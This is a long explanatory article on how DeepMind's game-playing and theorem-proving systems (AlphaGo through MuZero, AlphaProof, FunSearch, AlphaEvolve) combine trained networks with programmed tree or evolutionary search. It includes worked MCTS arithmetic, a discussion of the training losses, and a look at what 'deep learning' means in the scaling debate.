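# What AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve show about deep learning and search

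## What these systems are and what is disputed about them

AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve are artificial intelligence (AI) systems from the London laboratory DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. AlphaGo plays the board game Go. AlphaZero plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, AlphaProof proves mathematical theorems, and AlphaEvolve writes computer programs that solve problems in mathematics and engineering. Each combines a neural network, which learns from data, with a search procedure that programmers wrote to generate and compare many candidate moves, proofs or programs. Four related systems from the same laboratory, AlphaGo Zero, MuZero, FunSearch and AlphaProof Nexus, combine the same two parts.

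Their results drew attention well outside the field. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. More than 200 million people watched, according to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

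Supporters of scaling, who expect general methods to get most of the way to human-level AI with more computation, cite these systems as evidence for their view. Critics of deep learning cite the same systems as evidence that networks need hand-written rules and symbols around them. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because they use "deep learning" in different senses.

### One Go position

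In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than their opponent. When AlphaGo chose move 37 in the second game in Seoul, at most 36 of the 361 points held a stone, so it had at least 325 free points to consider, and each choice opened hundreds of replies. No computer can follow every line of play to its end. Hassabis puts the number of possible positions at 10^170, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

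A neural network, a large mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, gives a quick judgement instead. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, first published in *Nature* in November 2025, describes it as layers of nodes with weighted connections, which training adjusts. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the network inside AlphaZero. It receives a Go position as 17 grids of numbers, which record the stones in the current position and the seven before it, and which colour is to play. It returns a policy, which is a set of 362 probabilities, one for each point and one for passing, and a value, which is a single number that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. AlphaGo had separate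 policy and value networks, which *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) introduced.

AlphaZero starts training with random weights, so its first judgements are worthless. It plays against itself (self-play), and a training program uses the games to adjust the weights a little at a time. The adjustments bring the value closer to the games' results and the policy closer to the moves the search selected. For Go, this training used 21 million games.

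The simulator is a much simpler program. Given the position before move 37 and the point where Black plays, it computes the next position, removing any captured stones. It contains the rules of Go but no information about which moves are good.

Explicit search is a programmed procedure, outside the network's weights, that generates and compares many candidates. AlphaGo and its successors use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations and spends more effort on the branches that look promising. The search uses the policy to select moves to examine, the simulator to compute the resulting positions, and the value function to rate them. It repeats this many times before choosing a move.

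Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move was a mistake. According to Hassabis, about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. AlphaGo could not have proved the move was good when it played it, because the value it assigns to a position is only an estimate and the rules of Go determine a winner only when the game is over. One also cannot tell from the board whether the foresight came mainly from the trained networks or from the programmed search.

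### One short proof

In mathematics a program can check a finished answer exactly, provided someone writes the answer in a formal language. The usual choice is Lean, a language and proof assistant whose compiler checks every step. Here is a complete Lean proof that if two statements p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
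  exact h.right
  exact h.left
```

The first line states the theorem and names the assumption h. Each later line is a tactic, an elementary proof step. The tactic "constructor" splits the goal "q and p" into two goals, q and p. The next line proves q from the right half of the assumption, and the last line proves p from the left half. No goals remain, so Lean accepts the proof. If the writer had swapped "right" and "left", Lean would have given an error message.

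A program that accepts or rejects a finished answer in this way is a verifier. Lean's kernel, its core checking program, compares each step with the stated theorem. The kernel can also check stated properties of computer programs, and *Eureka* (2026), a public proving service, uses it for both theorems and programs. During a search, Lean also acts as the simulator, because it reports which goals are still open after every tactic. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), the paper on AlphaProof Nexus, describes another tactic, "sorry", which closes any goal without proving it. A user gives AlphaProof Nexus a theorem with "sorry" in place of the proof, and the system has to return a file without it.

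The kernel guarantees only that the formal statement has been proved. AlphaProof Nexus once proved a version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős in which "density" had the wrong technical sense. The proof was valid, but people had to correct the statement before the system solved the intended problem.

A verifier only accepts or rejects a proof, so it rejects a long proof with one gap just as it rejects nonsense. An evaluator gives even a flawed candidate a numerical score, so a search can improve the candidate in small steps. In one problem from *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), the goal is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming any triangles or loops of four lines. The evaluator counts the lines and subtracts a penalty for each forbidden shape.

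### Eight systems and their parts

The later systems replace the Go network with a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text that can write code and proofs. Several also use evolutionary search, a loop that stores scored candidates and uses the language model to alter the better ones.

| System | What is learned | What is programmed | What decides whether an answer is right |
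|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | A policy network and a value network, from human games and then self-play | Rules of Go, tree search, fast random playouts, some hand-made input features | The rules of Go, applied to the finished game |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | One network for both jobs, from self-play alone | Rules of Go, tree search | The rules of Go, applied to the finished game |
| AlphaZero (2017–18) | One network per game, from self-play alone | Rules of chess, shogi or Go, tree search, a format for boards and moves | The rules of the game: win, draw or loss |
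| MuZero (2019–20) | Policy, value, and a model that replaces the simulator inside the search | Tree search | The real game: its result, or the points scored in a video game |
| FunSearch (2023) | A language model, with no further training on the problem | Evolutionary search, usually a skeleton program to fill in | An evaluator that the user writes |
| AlphaProof (2024; *Nature* paper November 2025) | A language model that goes on learning from the proofs it finds | Search over proof steps, Lean | Lean |
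| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Gemini language models | Evolutionary search over whole files of code | An evaluator, usually from the user |
| AlphaProof Nexus (2026) | Gemini language models, with AlphaProof as an optional tool | A loop that feeds Lean's error messages back to the model, optional evolutionary search | Lean, plus experts who check that the formal statement fits the problem |

In the game-playing line, each system has less built-in knowledge than the one before. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, hand-made features and random playouts (Silver and Hassabis 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues 2019) lists three things AlphaZero's search uses the rules for: finding the position after a move, finding the legal moves, and recognising the end of a game. MuZero's search uses a learned model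 for all three, except that the real game still supplies the legal moves for the current position. Programmers still wrote the tree search itself.

In FunSearch and later systems, most of the learning happens before anyone picks a problem. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used an existing code-writing model without changing its weights, so only the store of programs improved during a run. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the same arrangement with stronger models. AlphaProof is the exception, because its language model trains on every proof that Lean accepts. At the Olympiad, people also translated the problems into formal language for it by hand.

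AlphaProof Nexus is the newest of the eight systems but no longer the strongest of its kind. It proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, or 9 percent. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested general language models on the same 492 conjectures at a similar cost, and the best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 30 percent. Those models' proofs also had to pass a verifier.

### Two meanings of "deep learning"

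The narrow definition of deep learning covers only a trained network, which takes in a position or a question and computes an answer using its weights alone. AlphaZero's network fits this definition, but AlphaZero as a whole also includes a simulator and a tree search. All eight systems have parts that fall outside the definition.

On the wide definition, deep learning means any system whose strength comes from trained networks, whatever programmers have put around them. All eight systems count as deep learning on this definition if their strength does come from their networks, which is a factual claim that anyone who adopts the definition has to defend.

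Both definitions have borderline cases. Read strictly, the narrow one excludes a chatbot that writes a few lines of Python and runs them to do a sum. It is also unclear whether the narrow definition covers AlphaZero's network when it plays alone, since no search runs during the game but the network learned its moves by imitating a search. Stockfish, a leading chess program, is a borderline case for the wide definition. The 2016 version that Silver and colleagues describe had no neural network, only a fast search and a scoring formula designed by people. Today's version, as Scientific American notes, pairs a network with a tree of allowable moves, and it is hard to say how much of the program's strength must come from the network before it counts as deep learning.

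Suppose a sceptic claims that deep learning will not produce general agents, meaning single systems that can pursue many kinds of goal in many settings without anyone rebuilding or retraining them for each. Some years later, a company sells a system that plans chemistry experiments, manages a warehouse and repairs software. Inside it, a trained network proposes plans, and a programmed search tries them in a simulator and keeps the best. On the narrow definition of deep learning, this system does not refute the claim, because the network did not do it alone, but on the wide definition it does, assuming the network supplied most of the strength. The facts about the machine are the same in both cases. If the company had sold a bare network with the same abilities, the sceptic would have been wrong on either definition.

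The wording of surveys matters for the same reason. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. According to Scientific American, the vast majority said no. Because the question said "alone", it used the narrow definition, so a member who expects a much larger descendant of AlphaGo to succeed could have voted with the majority. Hassabis expects a combination of Gemini's models of the world, AlphaGo's search and planning techniques, and specialised tools to be critical for artificial general intelligence, so he could accept the sceptic's claim under the narrow definition and still reject it under the wide one.

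Researchers attach rival labels even to systems that do the same job. *h1* (2026) and *ProofEvolve* (2026) both describe programs that prove theorems in Lean. The subtitle of *h1* refers to the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 claim that search and learning that use growing computation beat built-in human knowledge in the long run. The subtitle of *ProofEvolve* uses the word "neuro-symbolic", which means combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

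### What each kind of evidence can settle

Choosing a definition still leaves factual questions, and the evidence needed to answer them depends on the definition. A system's design shows what programmers supplied and what came from training, and this is enough to classify the system under the narrow definition. The wide definition depends on how much each part contributes, which the design alone cannot establish.

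Ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component, come closer to measuring what each component contributes. If AlphaZero plays without its tree search, the fall in its Elo rating (a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four) measures what the search was adding. This measurement applies only to the network, game and thinking time tested, and a larger network might lose less. The result also depends on whether the experimenters remove the search only during play or during training as well.

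Neither kind of evidence applies far beyond games and proofs, where the simulator or verifier is exact. Tasks such as running a warehouse or writing a business plan have no exact simulator or verifier. Cases where the simulator is a learned approximation, or where the verifier has gaps, are therefore more relevant to general agents. They can show how quickly performance falls as the feedback gets worse, at least for the errors tested.

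The results show what each design has achieved and what resources it used, but they seldom isolate the cause. *OEIS Open* compared systems that differed in both the language model and the program around it, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the gap between 30 and 9 percent.

Silver and colleagues used one algorithm for three games but trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each, and the instance that plays chess cannot play Go. Showing that a trained agent is general, and not just the method used to train it, would require testing one trained system on many tasks.

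Evidence on safety bears on whether an agent with a separate search procedure is easier to inspect and control than one whose choices come straight from a network. The answer would matter even if both kinds of agent were equally capable. Finally, observers have been drawing conclusions about general agents from these systems since AlphaGo's victory, and enough time has passed to test their reasoning by comparing some of those forecasts with what happened.

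## How the game-playing systems combine a network with tree search

AlphaGo Zero is the easiest of the game-playing systems to start with, because it uses one network and one search, and trains without human games. Its search combines many of the network's quick estimates into a better one, which the network is then trained to match. AlphaZero and MuZero use the same loop. The original AlphaGo had a similar search but used it mostly after training.

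### One search in AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the network as a function, (p, v) = f(s), where s is the position, p is the policy, and v is the value for the player to move. A single stack of layers does most of the computation for both outputs. It slides 3×3 filters across the board, so a pattern of stones produces the same response wherever it appears. Two short branches at the end turn the shared result into p and v.

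The search builds a tree with the current position at its root. Each branch from a position represents one legal move, and the program keeps four numbers for it:

- P, the prior probability, which the network gave the move before any search
- N, the number of times the search has gone through the move
- W, the sum of the values the search has found beyond it
- Q, the average of those values, which is W divided by N

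The search then runs many simulations, each of which adds one position to the tree. A simulation begins at the root and repeatedly follows the move with the largest Q + U, where

U = c · P · √(total visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + N)

The simulation continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, called a leaf. The simulator computes the leaf position, and the network evaluates it once. The resulting p becomes the priors for the new branches. The program then carries v back up the path, adding one to each move's visit count and recalculating its average. Because a good position for Black is a bad one for White, the value changes sign at each level. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program uses the real score instead of the network's estimate.

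Q is high for moves that have turned out well so far. U is high for moves that the network rated highly but the search has rarely visited, and it shrinks with each visit to the move. Early in a search, the choice of move therefore depends mostly on the network's priors. Later it depends mostly on the average results in Q, because a move's visit count grows faster than the square root of the total visit count. The constant c sets the balance between Q and U.

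AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then turned the visit counts at the root into a list of move probabilities, π, by raising each count to the power 1/τ, where τ is a "temperature", and dividing by the sum of the results. At τ = 1, a move with twice the visits is twice as likely to be played. As τ approaches zero, the probability of playing the most-visited move approaches 1. The program kept the part of the tree below the chosen move for its next search.

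### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves, c is 1, and the search has made nine visits, so the square root of the total number of visits is 3.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.6 × 3 / 9 = 0.20 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.3 × 3 / 2 = 0.45 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 3 / 1 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

B has the highest score, so the next simulation goes through B. Its average of 0.55 is higher than A's but comes from a single evaluation. If the new leaf beyond B is worth only 0.1, B's average falls to (0.55 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.325. With ten visits now in total, A's score becomes 0.71 and B's 0.64, so the following simulation goes through A again.

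If the search stopped after those ten visits, the visit shares would be 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. With τ = 1, these shares are π. They become the training target in place of the network's prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The example also shows why the program chooses the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average value. One simulation earlier, B had the higher average because of one optimistic estimate, so choosing by average would have selected it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* explains that AlphaGo chooses the most-visited move because visit counts are less sensitive to outliers.

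C has had no visits, but its U grows with the total number of visits. If the averages for A and B stayed at 0.50 and 0.325, C would get its first visit on the 39th simulation, so a search of 1,600 simulations would test it but a search of 20 would not.

### Self-play training

During self-play, AlphaGo Zero runs a search like this for every move of both players. For each position s it stores the search probabilities π. When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules and adds the result z, which is +1 if the player to move at s went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this loss:

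l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network estimated v = 0.2, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if the player won and (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 if the player lost.

The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. In the worked example it equals −(0.8 × log 0.6 + 0.2 × log 0.3), or about 0.65. If the network returned exactly 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the term would fall to 0.50, the lowest value possible for that target. Each training step adjusts the weights to move the network's probabilities a little toward the search's, so the next time a similar position arises, the search starts with a higher prior for A.

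The third term penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising its training games. The constant c in this term is 0.0001 and is unrelated to the c in the search formula.

In its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. The network trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, each batch drawn from the most recent 500,000 games. A program that learns only from its own games could settle into a narrow style, so the designers added randomness. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program sampled its move from π. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter, so that even a move with a tiny prior might be searched. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it in generating training games only if it won more than 55 percent.

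Silver and colleagues describe the whole procedure as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between policy evaluation and policy improvement. Policy evaluation estimates how well the current way of playing does, using the results of the self-play games. Policy improvement uses those estimates to find a better way of playing, through the search. Early in training, information about good play has to come from the scores of finished games. Once the network can judge positions near the end of a game, the search can use those judgements to improve earlier moves.

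A game of 200 moves gives 200 separate search results as training targets but only one outcome, which all 200 positions share. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) argues that having so few outcomes can make the system slower to learn values and therefore slower to find better policies.

### When search improves on the network

The loop works only if π is usually better than p, which is not guaranteed. The difference was large in AlphaGo Zero, where the finished program rated about 2,100 Elo points above its own network playing without search.

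*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez et al., 2022) states the requirement as an inequality in which the expected value of the move the search selects is at least as high as that of a move drawn from the network's own probabilities. In the worked example, suppose the true values of A, B and C are 0.50, 0.325 and 0. Drawing a move from the network's probabilities then gives an average value of 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.325 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.3975. Drawing from the visit shares gives 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.325 = 0.465, so the search has improved the policy.

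Now suppose C is worth 0.9. The prior gives C a probability of 0.1, which raises the prior's average to 0.4875. The average under the visit shares is still 0.465, because the search never visited C. Training the network on the visit shares would make it worse in this position. The two averages are equal when C is worth 0.675.

Danihelka and colleagues give a more extreme example. The network assigns three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last move has any value. A program that examines the two most probable moves and plays the better one scores 0, whereas drawing a move from the network's own probabilities would score 0.2 on average. They propose drawing the moves to examine at random, without repeats, and reusing the same random numbers in the final choice. They prove that this never does worse than the network on average, provided the values of the examined moves are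 correct. The new method matched the existing systems with large searches and did much better with small ones, including when training on a 9-by-9 Go board with as few as two simulations per move. The weakness therefore matters most when there are few simulations relative to the number of legal moves.

The search still needs accurate values, even with more simulations. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* states that search improves the policy provided that the value estimates are accurate enough under the current policy. If the leaf beyond B had been worth 0.9 and the network had estimated it at 0.1, the search would have wrongly moved visits from B to A, and training would have copied the mistake into the priors. Only the results of real games can correct such an error, and this takes many games.

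A mathematical analysis explains what the visit counts compute. According to Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, the visit shares approximate the probabilities y that maximise

Q · y − λ · KL(p, y), where λ = c · √N / (number of moves + N)

Here N is the total number of visits. The first part is the average value of a move drawn from y. The second part penalizes moving away from the network's prior, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. In the worked example, λ is about 0.24 after 10 visits and would be about 0.025 after 1,600. The search therefore stays close to the prior when there are few visits and relies mainly on the values it has found as visits increase.

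The designers wrote the selection formula by hand, drawing loosely on the mathematics of choosing between slot machines. Grill and colleagues found that it approximately optimizes an objective that is also common in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) without tree search. They then replaced the visit shares with the exact solution, and the resulting program beat the original on Atari video games and control tasks, most clearly when it ran few simulations. Their result makes the formula look more like a rough version of a general learning rule than a technique specific to games. The new program still needs the tree to supply the values.

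### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo took many more steps to train. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* describes four trained components. The first was a policy network that learned to predict human moves from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games on an internet Go server. It chose the human player's move in 57 percent of positions it had not seen before. The second was a much simpler rollout policy, which was right only 24 percent of the time but took 2 microseconds per move, compared with the policy network's 3 milliseconds. The third was a copy of the policy network that improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The fourth was a value network that learned to predict the results of the third network's games.

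At each leaf, AlphaGo averaged two estimates. One came from the value network. The other was based on the winner of a playout, in which the rollout policy quickly played the game to its end, choosing moves at random according to its probabilities. The priors came from the policy network that imitated people, even though the self-play version was the stronger player. The designers' explanation was that people choose a varied set of promising moves, which gives the search more to explore, whereas the self-play network had concentrated on a single best move.

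People also built Go knowledge into AlphaGo's input. The networks received 48 grids of numbers for each position, including grids that showed how many empty points were next to each group of stones and how many stones a move would capture. Two grids recorded whether a move would start or escape a ladder, a chain of forced captures that can run across the whole board.

The published version of AlphaGo did not use search to train its networks. In the version that beat Lee Sedol, the value network learned from fast games that the full program, including its search, played against itself, and the designers repeated this process several times. In AlphaGo Zero, every training target came from the search.

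Silver and colleagues tested what the human games had contributed. They trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to imitate human players. It correctly predicted 54 percent of professional moves, compared with 49 percent for the self-play network, but the self-play version was beating it within 24 hours of training. They also compared AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning and search algorithms but started from human games and kept the hand-made features and playouts. Master had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. These comparisons are evidence that Go programs can do without human examples, but they don't test whether the programs need search, because all of them used it. One drawback of learning without the hand-made features was that AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders,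 which human beginners learn early, only late in its training.

The designers listed the knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero still received. It had the complete rules, a scoring method that works even for unfinished positions, and a network whose shape matched the grid of the board. The designers also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. The program used this symmetry to turn each training position into eight, and during the search it randomly rotated or reflected each leaf before the network evaluated it.

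AlphaZero gave up the eightfold increase in data from board symmetry, because chess and shogi lack that symmetry. Pawns move only forward, and castling differs between the two sides of the board. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) lists the other changes. The value became an expected result, to allow for draws. Training updated a single network continuously, without the 55 percent test. Nearly all settings were the same for the three games, apart from the learning-rate schedule and the amount of random noise, although each game needed its own training run. In Go, AlphaZero won 61 percent of its games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, even without the extra data.

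The network's design had also suited Go unusually well, because its filters were three points wide and Go stones interact with their neighbours. In chess, a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaZero still used the same type of network for chess, and it beat Stockfish, winning 155 of 1,000 games and losing 6. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Its advantage therefore had to come from which positions it examined and how well it judged them, both of which it had learned from self-play.

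### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero's search cannot take a step without the simulator, which limits it to problems whose rules somebody can write down exactly. MuZero replaces the simulator inside the search with three learned functions, which Schrittwieser and colleagues call representation, dynamics and prediction:

- **Representation**, s₀ = h(observations), turns the recent board positions or video-game screens into an internal state, which is a block of numbers.
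- **Dynamics**, (r, s′) = g(s, a), takes an internal state and a possible action, and returns the next internal state and the points the action is expected to earn.
- **Prediction**, (p, v) = f(s), returns move probabilities and a value, like AlphaZero's network, but from an internal state instead of a board.

Suppose the search is considering a move and then a reply. AlphaZero's simulator would place both stones and compute the resulting board. MuZero applies h once to the real position, applies g to the resulting internal state and the first move, and then applies g again to the new state and the reply. It then uses f to evaluate the final internal state. MuZero selects moves, averages values and counts visits much as AlphaZero does.

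To train the functions, the program takes a stretch of a game it has really played. It applies h to the starting position, then passes the next five real moves through g one at a time. At the start and after each move, it compares the predictions with what happened: p with the search's visit shares at that point, v with the eventual result, and r with the points earned. The loss adds up these errors:

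l = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the starting position and the five steps that follow. One loss trains all three functions together.

This loss only requires the internal state to support accurate predictions of the three quantities that the search uses. The state does not have to resemble a board, or even contain enough information to reconstruct one. In a video game, for example, it can omit a moving cloud that never affects the score. The drawback is that a person cannot read the internal state as a position and check whether the model has followed the rules.

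MuZero can check the real game for legal moves only at the root of the search tree. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network, which quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in real play. The search can also continue past the end of a game, so the network is trained to keep predicting the same result there.

Outside the search, MuZero still depends on the real game to determine when play is over and who won, according to lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College. It can plan without a simulator, but it needs to play millions of moves in a real game or an exact copy of one.

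### What people supplied to each system

| | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | Human games, then self-play | Self-play | Self-play | Self-play, or its own video-game play |
| Input | 48 grids, including hand-made Go features | Stones and colour to play | Grids based on each game's rules | Similar grids, or screen images and past actions |
| Value of a leaf | Half learned value, half playout | Learned | Learned | Learned |
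| Board symmetry | Supplied | Supplied | Not used | Not used |
| Next position during search | Supplied by the rules | Supplied by the rules | Supplied by the rules | Learned |
| Legal moves during search | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied at the root, learned below it |
| End of the game during search | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Learned |
| Result of the real game | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
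| Selection formula, averaging and visit counts | Programmed | Programmed | Programmed | Programmed |

The programmed tree search contains no facts about Go or chess, but its designers adjusted it. MuZero's search replaces the constant c with a quantity that rises slowly with the number of visits, from 1.25 at the start to about 1.29 after 800. It also rescales its averages to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found so far in the tree. Atari scores have no common upper limit, so without the rescaling the designers would have had to set a suitable range for each game.

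The designers also used their knowledge of the rules when they chose the network's input. AlphaZero's chess network received the last eight positions. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero's network the last 100 so that it could predict draws correctly. Some draws in chess depend on what happened over many earlier moves, and a network that saw only eight positions could not have learned to predict them. MuZero still had to learn the drawing rules from its games.

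## How AlphaProof, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

AlphaProof keeps most of AlphaZero's training loop but proves theorems in Lean instead of playing a board game. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep less of it. They search among whole programs written by a language model with fixed weights.

### Proving as a one-player game

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving as a game with one player. A position is the text Lean displays, which lists the available assumptions and the open goals. A move is a tactic, also written as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns either a new position or an error. The game ends when no goals remain or the computing budget runs out.

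The earlier theorem, that p and q together imply q and p, also has a proof in two moves:

```
theorem and_swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro P Q h
  simp [h]
```

| Position | Assumptions | Open goal | Tactics left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | For all P and Q, if P ∧ Q then Q ∧ P | 2 |
| After "intro P Q h" | P and Q are statements, and h says that both are true | Q ∧ P | 1 |
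| After "simp [h]" | | None | 0 |

The tactic "intro" adds two arbitrary statements to the proof, along with an assumption, named h, that both are true. The tactic "simp" then uses h to simplify the goal until nothing is left to prove.

The reward is −1 for every tactic, so the total reward for this proof is −2 from the start and −1 from the middle position. AlphaProof's value output predicts that total, so it estimates how many tactics remain, whereas the value in Go estimates who will win.

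A single tactic can do much more than a move in Go. In one problem from the 2020 Olympiad, four numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 add up to 1, and the task is to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ is less than 1. AlphaProof's proof, which Hubert and colleagues print in full, has just two main tactics. The first brings in a standard inequality between geometric and arithmetic means from Mathlib, Lean's library of proved mathematics. The second calls "nlinarith", a procedure programmers wrote to prove inequalities, and gives it hints such as the cube of a − b. Lean therefore gives AlphaProof ready-made mathematical tools as well as rules.

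### How the search handles tactics and split goals

AlphaProof's network is a language model with 3 billion parameters. It has a policy output, which writes tactics, and a value output. The search uses nearly the same selection formula as AlphaZero, but proofs required several changes.

In Go, the network can assign a probability to each of the 362 possible moves, but a tactic can be any piece of text, so AlphaProof's network writes six candidate tactics when the search reaches a new position. Lean runs them all, and the search drops those that fail and merges those that lead to the same position. If the search returns to a position often enough, the network writes six more. Under the published settings, the second batch comes after about 2,150 visits and the third after about 6,840.

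The same settings give the network's probabilities almost no effect on selection, because the formula uses the 200th root of each probability, which turns 0.5 into 0.997 and 0.001 into 0.966. The network guides the search mainly through the tactics it generates and the values it estimates. The search converts each estimate of the remaining steps to a number between 0 and 1, so that one step left counts as 1, ten steps as about 0.91, and fifty as about 0.61.

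At most positions, the search needs only one tactic that works, but some tactics, such as "constructor", split a goal into several that must all be proved. At a split, the search replaces Q in the selection formula with 1 − Q, so it favours the unproved goal that looks hardest. This reduces the work wasted on easier goals if the hardest one turns out to be impossible.

When a tactic splits a goal into parts, AlphaProof bases the split's value on the longest branch. Suppose one tactic splits a goal into two parts that need five steps each, and another splits it into parts that need two and eight. Both proofs have eleven steps in total, including the split. Under AlphaProof's reward, the first counts as six steps and the second as nine. Hubert and colleagues considered adding up the branches instead, but chose this rule because it encourages splits into subgoals of similar difficulty.

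AlphaZero has to commit to a move before its opponent can reply. AlphaProof has no opponent, and Lean can restore any earlier proof state, so AlphaProof runs one continuous search for the whole proof without committing to a tactic along the way.

### Turning one million problems into 80 million

AlphaZero can generate unlimited training games from one opening position. In mathematics, each theorem is a separate starting position, so AlphaProof needed many different problems to train on. People have written far fewer problems in the formal language Lean than in ordinary language, so AlphaProof's designers used a language model to translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements, a process called autoformalisation.

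Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated similar reasoning for the other translations, producing about 7,000 training examples for a specialised version of the same model. That version was then trained further by translating problems whose correct translations were known. AlphaProof briefly searched for a proof that each new translation was equivalent to the correct one. The translations it proved equivalent became further training examples, bringing the total to about 70,000.

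The designers then gave the translator about one million problems. They collected several different translations of each problem and repeated the process as the translator improved, which produced about 80 formal statements per problem. Some problems ask for an answer, such as all the numbers with a certain property, so there is nothing to prove until someone proposes one. For these, the designers added plausible answers to the formal statements.

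Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the final translator's first attempt was correct 60 percent of the time overall, 81 percent in algebra and 33 percent in combinatorics. Mistranslations matter much less in training than when a user wants a proof of a particular theorem, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

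### What AlphaProof learns from

AlphaZero starts with random weights, whereas AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics, and then on about 300,000 examples of tactics from human proofs in Mathlib. It then started learning from its own proofs.

A scheduling program selects a statement and chooses at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it. New statements, and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, get the highest priority. Statements that it has failed to solve in eight attempts get a tenth of that priority, and those it has proved twelve times in a row get a thousandth. The first attempt at a statement gets 250 simulations, and each recent failure raises that number by 17 percent, up to 16,000. This schedule keeps most of the practice on statements near the limit of what AlphaProof can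 solve. In self-play, the opponent keeps the difficulty near the network's limit automatically, because it improves along with the network.

When a search succeeds, the policy trains on the tactics in the finished proof, and the value output trains on the number of steps that remained at each point. The system discards failed searches. AlphaZero, by contrast, learns from every search it runs, including those from games it lost, because its policy is trained to match the share of visits the search gave each move. AlphaProof's network copies only tactics from proofs that Lean has accepted, but its value output gets no examples of dead ends, so it has to score them by their resemblance to positions that did lead to proofs. Human proofs from Mathlib still make up a tenth of the training examples.

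Translating the problems took more computation than learning to prove them. Hubert and colleagues put the translation at about 100,000 TPU-days and the main training at about 80,000. A TPU-day is one day of work by one of Google's AI chips.

### Training on variants of one problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can train further for that one problem. Hubert and colleagues call this two-stage process test-time reinforcement learning.

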